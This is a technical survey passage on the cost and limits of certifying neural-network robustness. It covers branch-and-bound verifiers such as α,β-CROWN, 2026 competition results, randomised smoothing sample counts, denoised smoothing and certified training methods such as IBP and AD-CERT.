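$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5) + 0.2.$$

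The true minimum of $y$ is 0.2, so the prediction is stable. Both ReLUs are unstable, so the linear bounds described earlier replace the first with a lower line $sx$ and the second with its upper line $(x + 1)/4$. This gives $y \ge (s - 0.5)x - 0.3$. The usual slopes, $s = 0$ and $s = 1$, both give a lower bound of −0.8. The best slope, $s = 0.5$, gives −0.3, which is still too low to prove that the prediction is stable.

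Splitting the first ReLU gives two cases. If $x < 0$, both ReLUs output zero and $y = 0.2$. If $x \ge 0$, the first ReLU equals $x$. The second has a smaller range, so its upper line tightens to $x/2$ and $y \ge x - x + 0.2 = 0.2$. This one split completes the proof, even though the second ReLU is still unstable in one half. In a problem with 30 unstable ReLUs, proving a subproblem after five splits rules out counterexamples in up to 33 million sign patterns.

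If a counterexample exists, the order of the search also affects how long it takes to find. In a small example from Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, the bound on the whole problem is −2.1, and the first split gives two halves with bounds of −2 and −1.8. Searching the subproblems in the order they were created takes seven bound computations to find a counterexample, while starting with the half that has the lower bound takes five. They report speedups of up to 80 times on larger CIFAR-10 problems, mostly for inputs that turn out not to be robust. Reordering does little to speed up a proof of robustness, which has to cover every subproblem.

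### α,β-CROWN

The leading tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with the CROWN method of linear bounds. The α stands for the slopes of the lower lines. The tool adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound, rather than fixing them by a rule. In the example, it would find $s = 0.5$ this way.

The β accounts for splits. Suppose a subproblem assumes that some ReLU's input $z$ is at least zero. For any $\beta \ge 0$, subtracting $\beta z$ from the lower bound never raises it inside that subproblem, so the bound stays valid there. The same term raises the bound at points outside the subproblem, where $z$ is negative. This helps because the final step minimises over the whole perturbation set, including points that the split has excluded. The tool optimises β along with the slopes and still computes the bound by ordinary back-substitution.

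Optimising slopes is slower than computing the bounds once. On ten MNIST images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, Li, Kazi and colleagues measured 2.2 milliseconds for CROWN and 112 milliseconds for the version with optimised slopes. The average gap between the bound and the true minimum fell only from 42.7 to 35.5. Splitting has to close most of the remaining gap.

The subproblems are independent, so a GPU can bound many at once. But if every subproblem needs splitting, their number doubles with each level, so a GPU that can bound 1,024 subproblems in the time one would take gets only ten levels further. α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, extra constraints that exclude impossible combinations of values, and passes some smaller networks to a conventional solver.

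### Solvers and semidefinite bounds

A mixed-integer solver works on the whole problem as a set of linear constraints, with a variable $a$ for each unstable ReLU that must be 0 or 1. For a ReLU with input $z$ in $[l, u]$ and output $v$, the constraints are

$$v \ge 0, \quad v \ge z, \quad v \le ua, \quad v \le z - l(1 - a).$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $v = z$, and $a = 0$ forces $v = 0$. The encoding is exact, so a solver that finishes gives the true minimum lead. On 100 CIFAR-10 problems, Li, Kazi and colleagues found that solving time grew almost exponentially with the number of these variables, from milliseconds to hundreds of seconds, and many runs hit the limit of 2,500 seconds. Their optimiser was about a hundred times faster once there were more than 120 variables, but it searches for low points and so can only find counterexamples. They still rely on β-CROWN for proofs.

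Semidefinite methods compute tighter bounds. Linear bounds treat each ReLU separately, whereas a semidefinite relaxation also constrains the products of pairs of neurons, using a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. This suits ℓ2 balls, which limit all the input changes jointly. But the matrix has a row and a column for each neuron, so a network with 10,000 neurons needs 100 million entries. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider these methods computationally prohibitive above 10,000 neurons.

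Their alternative, Affine-Image SDP-CROWN, uses semidefinite reasoning to derive better linear bounds, which then go through ordinary back-substitution. An earlier version enclosed the possible inputs to each layer's ReLUs in an ellipsoid lined up with the axes. Multiplying by a layer's weights usually tilts an ellipsoid, so the enclosure could be far too wide in some directions. The new version keeps the tilted shape. Doing this exactly would require a number $\sigma$ at least as large as every eigenvalue of a big matrix $M$, and the method instead uses a condition that is cheaper to check:

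$$\sigma \ge M_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{l_j}{l_i}\,|M_{ij}| \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The method also optimises the weights $l_i$, which can be any positive numbers. Any $\sigma$ that passes this test is large enough, so the result stays sound. In convolutional layers most entries of $M$ are zero, and the GPU program skips them.

Chiu and colleagues tested this on 14 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and limited every method that used branch and bound to 150 seconds per image. The table shows verified accuracy and average time for six of the networks. The first column of results is accuracy under attack, which is an upper limit on verified accuracy.

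| Network and ℓ2 radius | Under attack | β-CROWN | Affine-Image | Affine-Image with branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.15 | 98% | 29.5% (109 s) | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.25 | 98.5% | 2.5% (147 s) | 90.5% (4.4 s) | 96.5% (7.0 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 75.5% | 24% (105 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 63.5% | 12.5% (122 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) |
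| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 53% | 12.5% (118 s) | 37.5% (21 s) | 42% (43 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge, Lipschitz-regularised, 8/255 | 72.5% | 6% (139 s) | 66.5% (7.7 s) | 70.5% (14 s) |

The tighter bounds take longer to compute but leave far less to search. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, β-CROWN spent most of its 150 seconds on nearly every image and proved almost nothing, while the semidefinite version averaged seven seconds and came within two points of the ceiling. However, these results are for ℓ2 balls, where linear bounds are weakest. The networks in the first five rows are also small (roughly 5,000 to 6,000 neurons each), and the method supports only ReLU networks.

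### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. In 2026, the main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 (94%) on a machine with one 24-gigabyte GPU. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

A problem counts as "solved" if the verifier finds either a proof or a counterexample. α,β-CROWN found 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the problems come from one language benchmark whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 units. Even if α,β-CROWN solved all of those, it must have solved at least 91% of the rest.

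Results vary a lot between benchmarks. The last column below gives results for SuperSimple, a baseline that tries an attack and then α-CROWN, without splitting.

| Benchmark | Network | Average time limit | Problems | Proofs / counterexamples, α,β-CROWN | Solved, α,β-CROWN | Solved, SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 300 neurons | 116 s | 186 | 139 / 47 | 100% | 49.5% |
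| CORA (small images) | 7 layers of 250 neurons | 30 s | 180 | 25 / 127 | 84.4% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | residual networks, 2.5–3.8 million weights | 100 s | 200 | 127 / 33 | 80% | 16.5% |
| Challenging Certified Training | convolutional | 360 s | 60 | 27 / 11 | 63.3% | 18.3% |

The ACAS Xu problems originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The CIFAR-100 networks are much larger, though still small next to a modern image model. The CIFAR-100 benchmark's designers removed images that plain CROWN could verify, so 80% is the share of hard cases solved. That filter also partly explains SuperSimple's lack of proofs on this benchmark. Across the whole track, SuperSimple produced 544 proofs.

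Ladner and colleagues also count one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. They hope to eventually require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### Why the time varies so much

The last benchmark in the table came from a larger experiment. The benchmark's designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks that had undergone certified training, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Some images took under 10 seconds, some took between 100 and 1,000, and 2,994 of the 60,000 (5%) timed out. The timeout rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks.

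Much of this variation comes from how close the true minimum lead is to zero. If it is well above zero, even a loose bound proves the input robust. If it is well below, an attack usually finds a counterexample quickly. If it is near zero, the verifier has to keep splitting until the error in its bounds is smaller than the distance from the lead to zero. The number of unstable ReLUs also matters, and each extra level of splitting can double the work. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports search trees of 163 subproblems for one MNIST network and 2,535 for another.

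Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. Relusplitter, another competition benchmark, rewrites a network to have more unstable ReLUs but the same outputs, which makes the same property harder to verify.

A faster search helps but doesn't eliminate the slow cases. Ren and colleagues noticed that bounds nearly always improve further down the tree, so their tool makes several splits at once and skips the subproblems in between. This cut average time by 17% to 30% across five networks. Even with a 30% cut, an image that takes 1,000 seconds would still take over ten minutes.

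The slow cases can also take up most of the total running time. In Chiu and colleagues' test on CNN-A-Adv, 63.5% of images survived the attack and the verifier proved 49% robust, leaving 14.5% unresolved. If the reported average of 49 seconds covers only the images that survived, as seems likely from the figures, the unresolved images account for about 34 seconds of that average.

For a test set, a developer can count images that time out as uncertified, though this makes the results harder to interpret. In the six-network experiment, the wider of two CIFAR-10 networks had a certified accuracy of 60.3% at radius 2/255, against 66.0% for the narrower one. But verification timed out on 14.3% of images for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one, so the wider network could be more robust.

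A live service has to plan for slow queries. Suppose that 95% of queries take one second each and the other 5% run to a limit of 1,000 seconds. The median is one second, but the mean is about 51. At ten queries a second, with one GPU per query, the service would need about 510 GPUs instead of the 10 it would need if every query took one second, and one user in twenty would wait more than a quarter of an hour. The operator can't reliably identify the slow queries beforehand, because the size of the search tree only becomes clear as the search proceeds.

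Stopping the search after one second would cap the latency, but the verifier would no longer be complete. It would abstain on hard inputs, and an attacker could send such inputs on purpose to use up the full second each time.

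## Randomised smoothing and why it needs thousands of model runs

Bound propagation and exact search must work through every layer of a network, so the computation they need grows quickly with the network's size. Randomised smoothing uses only the model's outputs. As Cullen and colleagues note, it requires changes only before the input layer and after the output layer, so it suits almost any architecture. However, it has to run the model a great many times for each input.

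### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let $f$ be the base classifier, an ordinary trained model. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give when Gaussian noise is added to every value of the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\left[f(x + \varepsilon) = c\right], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the random noise added to each input value. The certificate covers the smoothed classifier $g$, not the base classifier $f$, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to serve $g$'s predictions.

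Suppose that $f$ returns class A on at least a share $\underline{p}$ of all noisy copies of $x$, and that $\underline{p}$ is more than 1/2. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ then returns A for every input within an ℓ2 distance

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$$

of $x$. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on the standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the curve to its left. It is 0 for a share of 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99. With σ = 0.5, a 90% share gives a radius of 0.64 and a 99% share gives 1.16.

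(The full theorem also uses an upper bound on the runner-up's share. In practice, most people set that bound to $1 - \underline{p}$, which gives the formula above. Cohen and colleagues found that this loses little, because the votes that don't go to A mostly go to a single rival.)

The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so the proof must cover the worst model that fits the observed share. Noisy copies of the original input $x$ form one cloud, and noisy copies of the attacked input $x + \delta$ form another. If we know only that $f$ returns A on some region holding, say, 90% of the first cloud, we must assume that this region holds as little of the second cloud as possible.

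We can build such a region by starting with the points where the ratio of the first cloud's density to the second's is highest, then adding points in decreasing order of that ratio until the region holds 90% of the first cloud. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, the ratio depends only on how far along the line from $x$ to $x + \delta$ a point lies. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to that line. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from hypothesis testing, proves that no other region is worse.

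With σ = 0.5 and a share of 90%, the boundary lies 0.64 beyond $x$. If the attacker moves the input by 0.4, at least 68% of the second cloud is still on A's side. If the attacker moves it by 0.64, the second cloud is centred on the boundary and the vote could be tied, so the certified radius is 0.64.

No method can prove a larger radius from the vote share alone, because $f$ might have that flat boundary. For a two-class linear classifier, which does have a flat boundary, the formula gives the exact distance to it. For other models, the true radius can be far larger than the certified one. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose smoothed prediction is the same everywhere, yet the theorem certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero at one input.

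### Certifying and predicting

Nobody can compute the exact vote share for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it by sampling:

1. Run the model on a small number of noisy copies, $n_0$, and pick the most common class.
2. Run it on $n$ fresh noisy copies and count the votes $k$ for that class.
3. Compute a lower bound $\underline{p}$ on the class's true share that is wrong with probability at most α.
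4. If $\underline{p}$ is more than 1/2, return the class and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$. Otherwise, abstain.

*Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to image-matching software, still treats this two-stage procedure as standard.

Step 3 usually uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is the value of $p$ at which a class with true share $p$ would get $k$ or more votes out of $n$ with probability α. If 66 of 100 copies vote for a class and α is 0.001, the bound is just above 0.5 and the certifier returns a tiny radius. With 65 votes, it abstains. The bound does not rely on a large-sample approximation, so it is valid for any $n$.

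Step 2 uses fresh copies because the winner of a vote tends to have been lucky in that vote. Suppose two classes each have a true share of exactly 50%. If the certifier chooses one class before the vote, that class has about a 0.1% chance of getting 66 or more votes out of 100. If it picks the winner afterwards, the chance doubles because either class could reach 66. *RRISE* (2026) describes a smoothing baseline that uses the same samples for both steps, so the baseline's stated failure probability may be too low.

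The bound must also apply to the winner's share of all noisy copies. AuditVotes, a published variant of smoothing, discards low-confidence votes before counting. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) points out that the AuditVotes code therefore bounds the winner's share of the retained votes, while the half-space argument in the accompanying proof concerns the share of all copies. If the filter retains 6,000 of 10,000 votes and 5,400 of those are for the winner, the winner has 90% of the retained votes but only 54% of the total. Ignoring sampling error, the radius at σ = 0.5 would be 0.64 with the first figure and 0.05 with the second.

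An operator who wants only the label, and not a certified radius, can use fewer samples. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure classifies $n$ noisy copies of the input and compares the votes for the top two classes. If a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it returns the winner. The probability that it returns a class other than $g(x)$ is at most α. At α = 0.001, with 100 votes divided between two classes, the winner needs at least 67. Even a unanimous vote needs 11 copies, because ten coin flips all land the same way with probability 1/512, which is greater than α.

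On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, this procedure took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies. It was correct on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies it took 15 seconds, was correct on 69% and abstained on 1%. The smoothed classifier was wrong on most of the images it abstained on with 100 copies, so using the smaller sample lowered accuracy by only four points. But even a user who doesn't want a certificate has to run 100 forward passes per image instead of one.

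An attacker can also exploit the abstention rule. Moving an input by slightly less than its true radius can bring the vote close to a tie, so the procedure abstains most of the time even though the prediction of $g$ does not change.

### How far a given number of samples reaches

Even when every copy gets the same answer, the number of samples limits the radius. If all $n$ votes agree, the Clopper-Pearson bound is the value of $p$ for which $p^n = \alpha$, so

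$$\underline{p} = \alpha^{1/n}, \qquad R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

The table gives this limit for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, along with the result for a borderline input on which 60% of the copies agree.

| Samples | $\underline{p}$, all agree | Radius | $\underline{p}$, 60% agree | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 | 0.44 | abstains |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 | 0.551 | 0.06 |
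| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 | 0.585 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 | 0.595 | 0.12 |
| unlimited | 1 | unlimited | 0.6 | 0.13 |

When every sample gets the same class, going from 100 samples to 1,000 adds 0.48 to the radius, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds only 0.31. A million samples would give a radius of about 2.17. A radius of σ needs at least 40 samples, 2σ about 300, 3σ about 5,100, 4σ about 218,000 and 5σ 24 million. Cohen and colleagues round the 4σ figure to $10^5$.

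For the borderline input, the true vote share limits the radius to only 0.13 however many samples the certifier takes, and most of the computation goes toward establishing that the share is above one half. An even chance of establishing this takes about 250 samples when the true share is 60% and about 24,000 when it is 51%, because the number of samples needed quadruples each time the margin over one half is halved. The certifier can't identify borderline inputs in advance. With a fixed budget, it uses as many passes on an input it fails to certify as on one it certifies easily.

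The number of samples depends much less on the allowed failure probability, α, than on the radius. When all the samples agree on the class, the number needed for a given radius is proportional to $\ln(1/\alpha)$, so going from one failure in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that their certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α. *LipNeXt* (2026), which advocates Lipschitz-bounded networks, therefore overstates the problem when it argues that lowering the failure rate takes significantly more samples. It also argues that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates rules out smoothing for security-critical uses, but whether it does depends on the application.

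False certificates also have little effect on published accuracy figures. They can occur only on inputs where $g$ is not robust at the stated radius, and Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for them. They report 49% certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images, and with the correction, the true figure for those images is at least 48%, with 99.9% confidence.

### Sample counts in 2019 and in 2026

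Cohen and colleagues used 100 samples to choose the class and 100,000 to certify it. On an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card of the time, this took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. At those speeds, certifying at a single noise level takes about 42 hours for the full CIFAR-10 test set and about 15 hours for 500 ImageNet images.

Some researchers still use the same number of samples. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, describe 10,000 to 100,000 passes per input as typical. In their tests on A100 GPUs, standard smoothing with 100,000 samples took 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image. The ImageNet time is no better than in 2019 despite the much faster GPU, probably because their base classifier is a vision transformer that needs several times as much computation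 as the earlier ResNet-50.

Small devices are far slower because they can run few copies in parallel. Lin and colleagues measured 91.8 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other embedded uses. They measured 690.9 seconds (about eleven and a half minutes) on a Raspberry Pi 4 with SqueezeNet, a compact network.

Other 2026 papers use fewer samples. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* reports a run with 100 samples for selection and 10,000 for estimation on each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, or 101 million passes in total. *RRISE* compares budgets of 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 samples. Zargarbashi and colleagues use the 2,000 per ImageNet image described earlier, which would take about 2.5 seconds at the speed Lin and colleagues measured on ImageNet.

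Zargarbashi and colleagues can use a budget of 2,000 model runs because they certify a radius of only 0.14. At their noise level of σ = 0.5, that radius requires the predicted class to have a true vote share of at least 61%. With α = 0.001, the class has to win about 64.5% of the votes in 1,950 samples for the image to be certified, or 61.5% in 100,000 samples. The extra 98,000 or so samples would help only images whose vote share falls between those two figures. At the same noise level, 1,950 samples could not certify a radius of 1.5 even if every vote agreed.

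*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* uses the fewest samples, 200. The smoothed model's accuracy under attack was up to 30 points higher than its certified accuracy, which the paper interprets as a sign that the Clopper-Pearson bound is conservative with so few samples. That may be part of the explanation, but the attacks may also have been weak, because they were designed against a different model and then transferred to the smoothed one.

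### What the noise level does

The radius is proportional to σ, so the obvious way to certify a larger one is to add more noise, but the model must still recognise the image through that noise. At σ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the noise on each value is half the range from black to white. Over a 224 × 224 colour image, the noise has an ℓ2 length of about 194, roughly a hundred times the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify.

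The table gives Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, with 100,000 samples per image. At radius 0 this is ordinary accuracy.

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

The zeros come from the sample limit on the radius, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.5. (The summary table in the 2019 paper lists σ = 0.5 for the 19% at radius 2.0. That must be a slip, because the radius is over the limit and the appendix gives the result for σ = 1.0.) More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy on all images, including unattacked ones.

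An operator has to choose σ before seeing the input. Each σ defines a different smoothed classifier, so a system that picked the σ with the largest radius for each input would be a different classifier again, and the theorem would not cover it. Larger images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so the noise partly averages out.

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radii are useless if the classifier can't classify noisy images accurately. When Lin and colleagues tested this at σ = 0.5, their smoothed CIFAR-10 model with ordinary training was correct on 8.4% of images, which is worse than guessing among ten classes because abstentions count as errors. With noisy images added to the training data, it was correct on 63.4%. On ImageNet the figures were 0.4% and 56.5%. The operator therefore usually has to retrain the model before smoothing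 it, although smoothing is often presented as something to wrap around an existing model. Each noise level would normally need a separately trained version.

### Denoised smoothing

Denoised smoothing avoids the retraining by cleaning each noisy copy before the classifier sees it. The denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier $f$, so the theorem and sampling procedure stay the same. Salman and colleagues proposed this in 2020, using denoisers they trained for the purpose. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced those denoisers with diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise.

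A diffusion model is trained on images mixed with Gaussian noise in varying proportions. At step $t$ of its schedule, the noisy image is

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1 - a_t}\;\mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $a_t$ falls as the noise increases. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so the two have to be matched. Dividing $x_t$ by $\sqrt{a_t}$ leaves the original image plus noise of variance $(1 - a_t)/a_t$. The certifier finds the step at which this equals $\sigma^2$, multiplies the noisy copy by $\sqrt{a_t}$, runs the denoiser at that step and passes the result to the classifier. One diffusion model can therefore handle any noise level on its schedule.

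A diffusion model usually runs hundreds of steps to generate a picture. Carlini and colleagues run only one step per copy, which takes less compute and also makes the classifier more accurate. A single step gives a blurry but mostly faithful image, while the full process adds sharp details that may belong to some other object.

Their ImageNet system used 10,000 samples per image. The table compares its certified accuracy with that of Cohen and colleagues' system and of the best specially trained system that Carlini and colleagues list for each radius.

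| Radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best specially trained | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% |

The advantage disappears at large radii. Carlini and colleagues suspect that when the noise is very heavy, the denoiser adds content that wasn't in the original image, and the classifier then labels that content instead. Some of the gain at small radii comes from the classifier, a large model with 88.6% accuracy on clean images. When they replaced the classifier in their CIFAR-10 system with a smaller one trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 63.0% to 55.7%, below the 60.4% of the best specially trained system without extra data. Briefly training the smaller classifier on denoised images raised certified accuracy to 63.8%.

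Every sample now needs a run of both the denoiser and the classifier. On ImageNet, the denoiser had 552 million weights and the classifier had 305 million. The smaller CIFAR-10 pair processed 825 noisy copies a second on an A100. At that rate, certifying one image with 100,000 samples takes two minutes, and certifying the full test set takes 14 days for each noise level.

Carlini and colleagues report a latency of "1.5 seconds per image" on ImageNet at a batch size of 32. At that rate, the 10,000 samples behind one certificate would take over four hours. If the figure is instead the time for a whole batch, which seems more likely for models of this size, a certificate takes about eight minutes.

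More denoising steps can improve accuracy, but they require many more model runs. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, a multi-step method that adds no fresh noise during denoising raised accuracy from 50.8% to 54.0% with the larger classifier, and from 35.8% to 53.8% with the smaller one. It ran the denoiser 35 times for each noisy copy, so a certificate based on 100,000 samples would need 3.5 million denoiser runs.

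## Networks trained or built to be cheap to certify

Smoothing requires computation for every certificate. A developer can avoid much of it by using more compute during training instead, either through certified training of an ordinary ReLU network or by building a Lipschitz-bounded one.

### Putting the bounds into the loss

The usual training loss is the cross-entropy. If $z_i$ is the true class's lead over rival class $i$, this loss is

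$$\mathcal{L} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_i e^{-z_i}\Big),$$

which is close to zero when every lead is large. Certified training replaces each lead with a lower bound that holds over the whole perturbation set. The usual way to compute that bound, as in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), is interval bound propagation (IBP). The loss rises as the leads shrink, so the new loss is at least as high as the loss on the worst input in the set.

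Suppose the true class has only one rival and leads it by 2 on the clean input. The best known attack cuts the lead to 0.5, and the interval bound guarantees only that the lead cannot fall below −1. The loss is 0.13 on the clean input, 0.47 on the attacked input and 1.31 at the interval bound, so the loss on the true worst input is between 0.47 and 1.31. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the attacked input, while certified training reduces the loss at the interval bound.

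Adversarial training alone can produce a network that is robust to attacks but hard to certify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network this way at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The network classified 73.3% of test images correctly under attack, but branch and bound certified only 1.2% of the first 500.

Training on intervals has to start slowly because intervals widen at every layer and a new network's bounds are too wide to learn from. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) choose initial weights that keep the widening steady. They train for one epoch (one pass through the training data) at radius zero, then raise the radius gradually over the next 80 to 120 epochs on CIFAR-10. Cullen and colleagues say that until recently, bound-based methods could handle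 few kinds of architecture.

### Why loose intervals train well

Training with interval bounds has usually produced better networks than training with tighter bounds, even though tighter bounds are closer to the true worst-case loss. De Palma attributes this to the smoothness and continuity of interval bounds, and Melis and colleagues cite earlier work that found tighter relaxations harder to optimise because the loss becomes discontinuous.

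The common rule for the lower line under an unstable ReLU sets its slope to either 0 or 1, so the line can jump when the slope switches. With an input range of [−1, 1.01], the slope is 1 and the line falls to −1 at the left end. With a range of [−1, 0.99], the slope is 0 and the line stays at 0. A tiny change in the weights can therefore move the bound by a whole unit, even though gradient descent relies on small steps having small effects. The interval rule does not have this jump.

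Training on intervals also penalises weights that rely on terms cancelling, which intervals can't track, so intervals are fairly accurate on the finished network. Melis and colleagues report that an earlier study found this effect only in IBP-based training. The penalty probably also rules out some useful functions, which would help explain why networks trained purely on intervals have low clean accuracy.

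It may be too early to dismiss tighter relaxations. De Palma points to theoretical work suggesting that networks trained with them can represent more functions, and to a 2025 method that smooths the loss to make such training practical.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

Recent methods aim for a loss between the two extremes. MTL-IBP simply takes a weighted average,

$$(1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{interval}}.$$

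SABR computes intervals over a small box around an input found by an attack, instead of the whole perturbation set. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.

None of these losses is a true upper bound, so a low training loss doesn't prove the network is robust, and the developer has to certify the finished network with a separate verifier. But the networks don't need much weight on the intervals to become verifiable. Melis and colleagues set α to 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, and to 0.5 at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, lowering α steadily raised clean accuracy. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed.

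The two newest methods add a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to match the teacher's activations just before the final layer. AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, trains it to reproduce, on an attacked image, the class probabilities that the teacher gives for the clean one. These probabilities set a finite target for the gap between two classes' logits. If the teacher gives one class 0.8 and another 0.1, the target gap is log 8, about 2.1, whereas training on the plain label always favors a larger gap.

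Melis and colleagues collected the following CIFAR-10 results, in percent. All the networks are seven-layer convolutional ReLU networks except SortNet, an architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1 for ℓ∞ distance.

| Method | Clean / certified, ℓ∞ radius 2/255 | Clean / certified, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 |
| TAPS or its variant STAPS | 77.1 / 64.2 | 50.0 / 35.3 |
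| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 |
| SortNet | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 |

At the smaller radius, mixing in attacks raised both clean and certified accuracy by about eight points or more. At the larger one, it improved clean accuracy but raised certified accuracy by only half a point. A better verifier could add at most 0.9 points there, because AD-CERT classified only 36.7% of images correctly under attack and the verifier had already certified 35.8%.

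The ranking of the newest methods is less certain than the table suggests. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist themselves at 2/255, they certified 59.8% of images, 5.4 points fewer than with AD-CERT. De Palma's own six runs of CC-Dist averaged 64.4%. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning and a different teacher might close some of the gap.

### What certified training costs

We can estimate how much computation AD-CERT training takes by adding up its parts. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, one to compute the outputs and two to work out how the weights should change. The interval part doubles this to six. Training on the attacked image adds another three, and running the teacher adds one. Each step of the attack adds about two. With the single attack step used at 8/255, the total is about 12 forward passes, or four times ordinary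 training. With the eight steps used at 2/255, it is about 26, or nearly nine times.

These estimates assume that intervals double the computation. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), which uses intervals to bound a model's parameters, puts interval matrix operations at up to four times the computation of ordinary ones. At that rate, the totals would be six and eleven times the computation of ordinary training.

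De Palma's training runs took about five hours on one GPU for CIFAR-10 and about four days for ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. In five hours, smoothing with 100,000 samples would certify only about 1,800 CIFAR-10 images at the speed Lin and colleagues measured.

However, the newer methods gain accuracy partly by requiring more computation during verification. A network trained purely on intervals can often be certified with intervals, which takes about two forward passes per input, while the mixed methods depend on branch and bound. De Palma's verification runs took under eight hours for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, or less than three seconds per test image on average, and about 12 days for the downscaled ImageNet. He considers this too slow to check individual inputs in real time. An operator who wants certificates on live queries may therefore have to accept the less accurate network.

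### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

A network has Lipschitz constant $K$ if moving the input a distance $r$ never moves its vector of scores by more than $Kr$. For ℓ2 distance, the constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. A ReLU has a constant of 1.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of layers applied in sequence gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. Ten layers that each have a constant of 2 give a bound of 1,024. The true constant may be far smaller, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches. For example, suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

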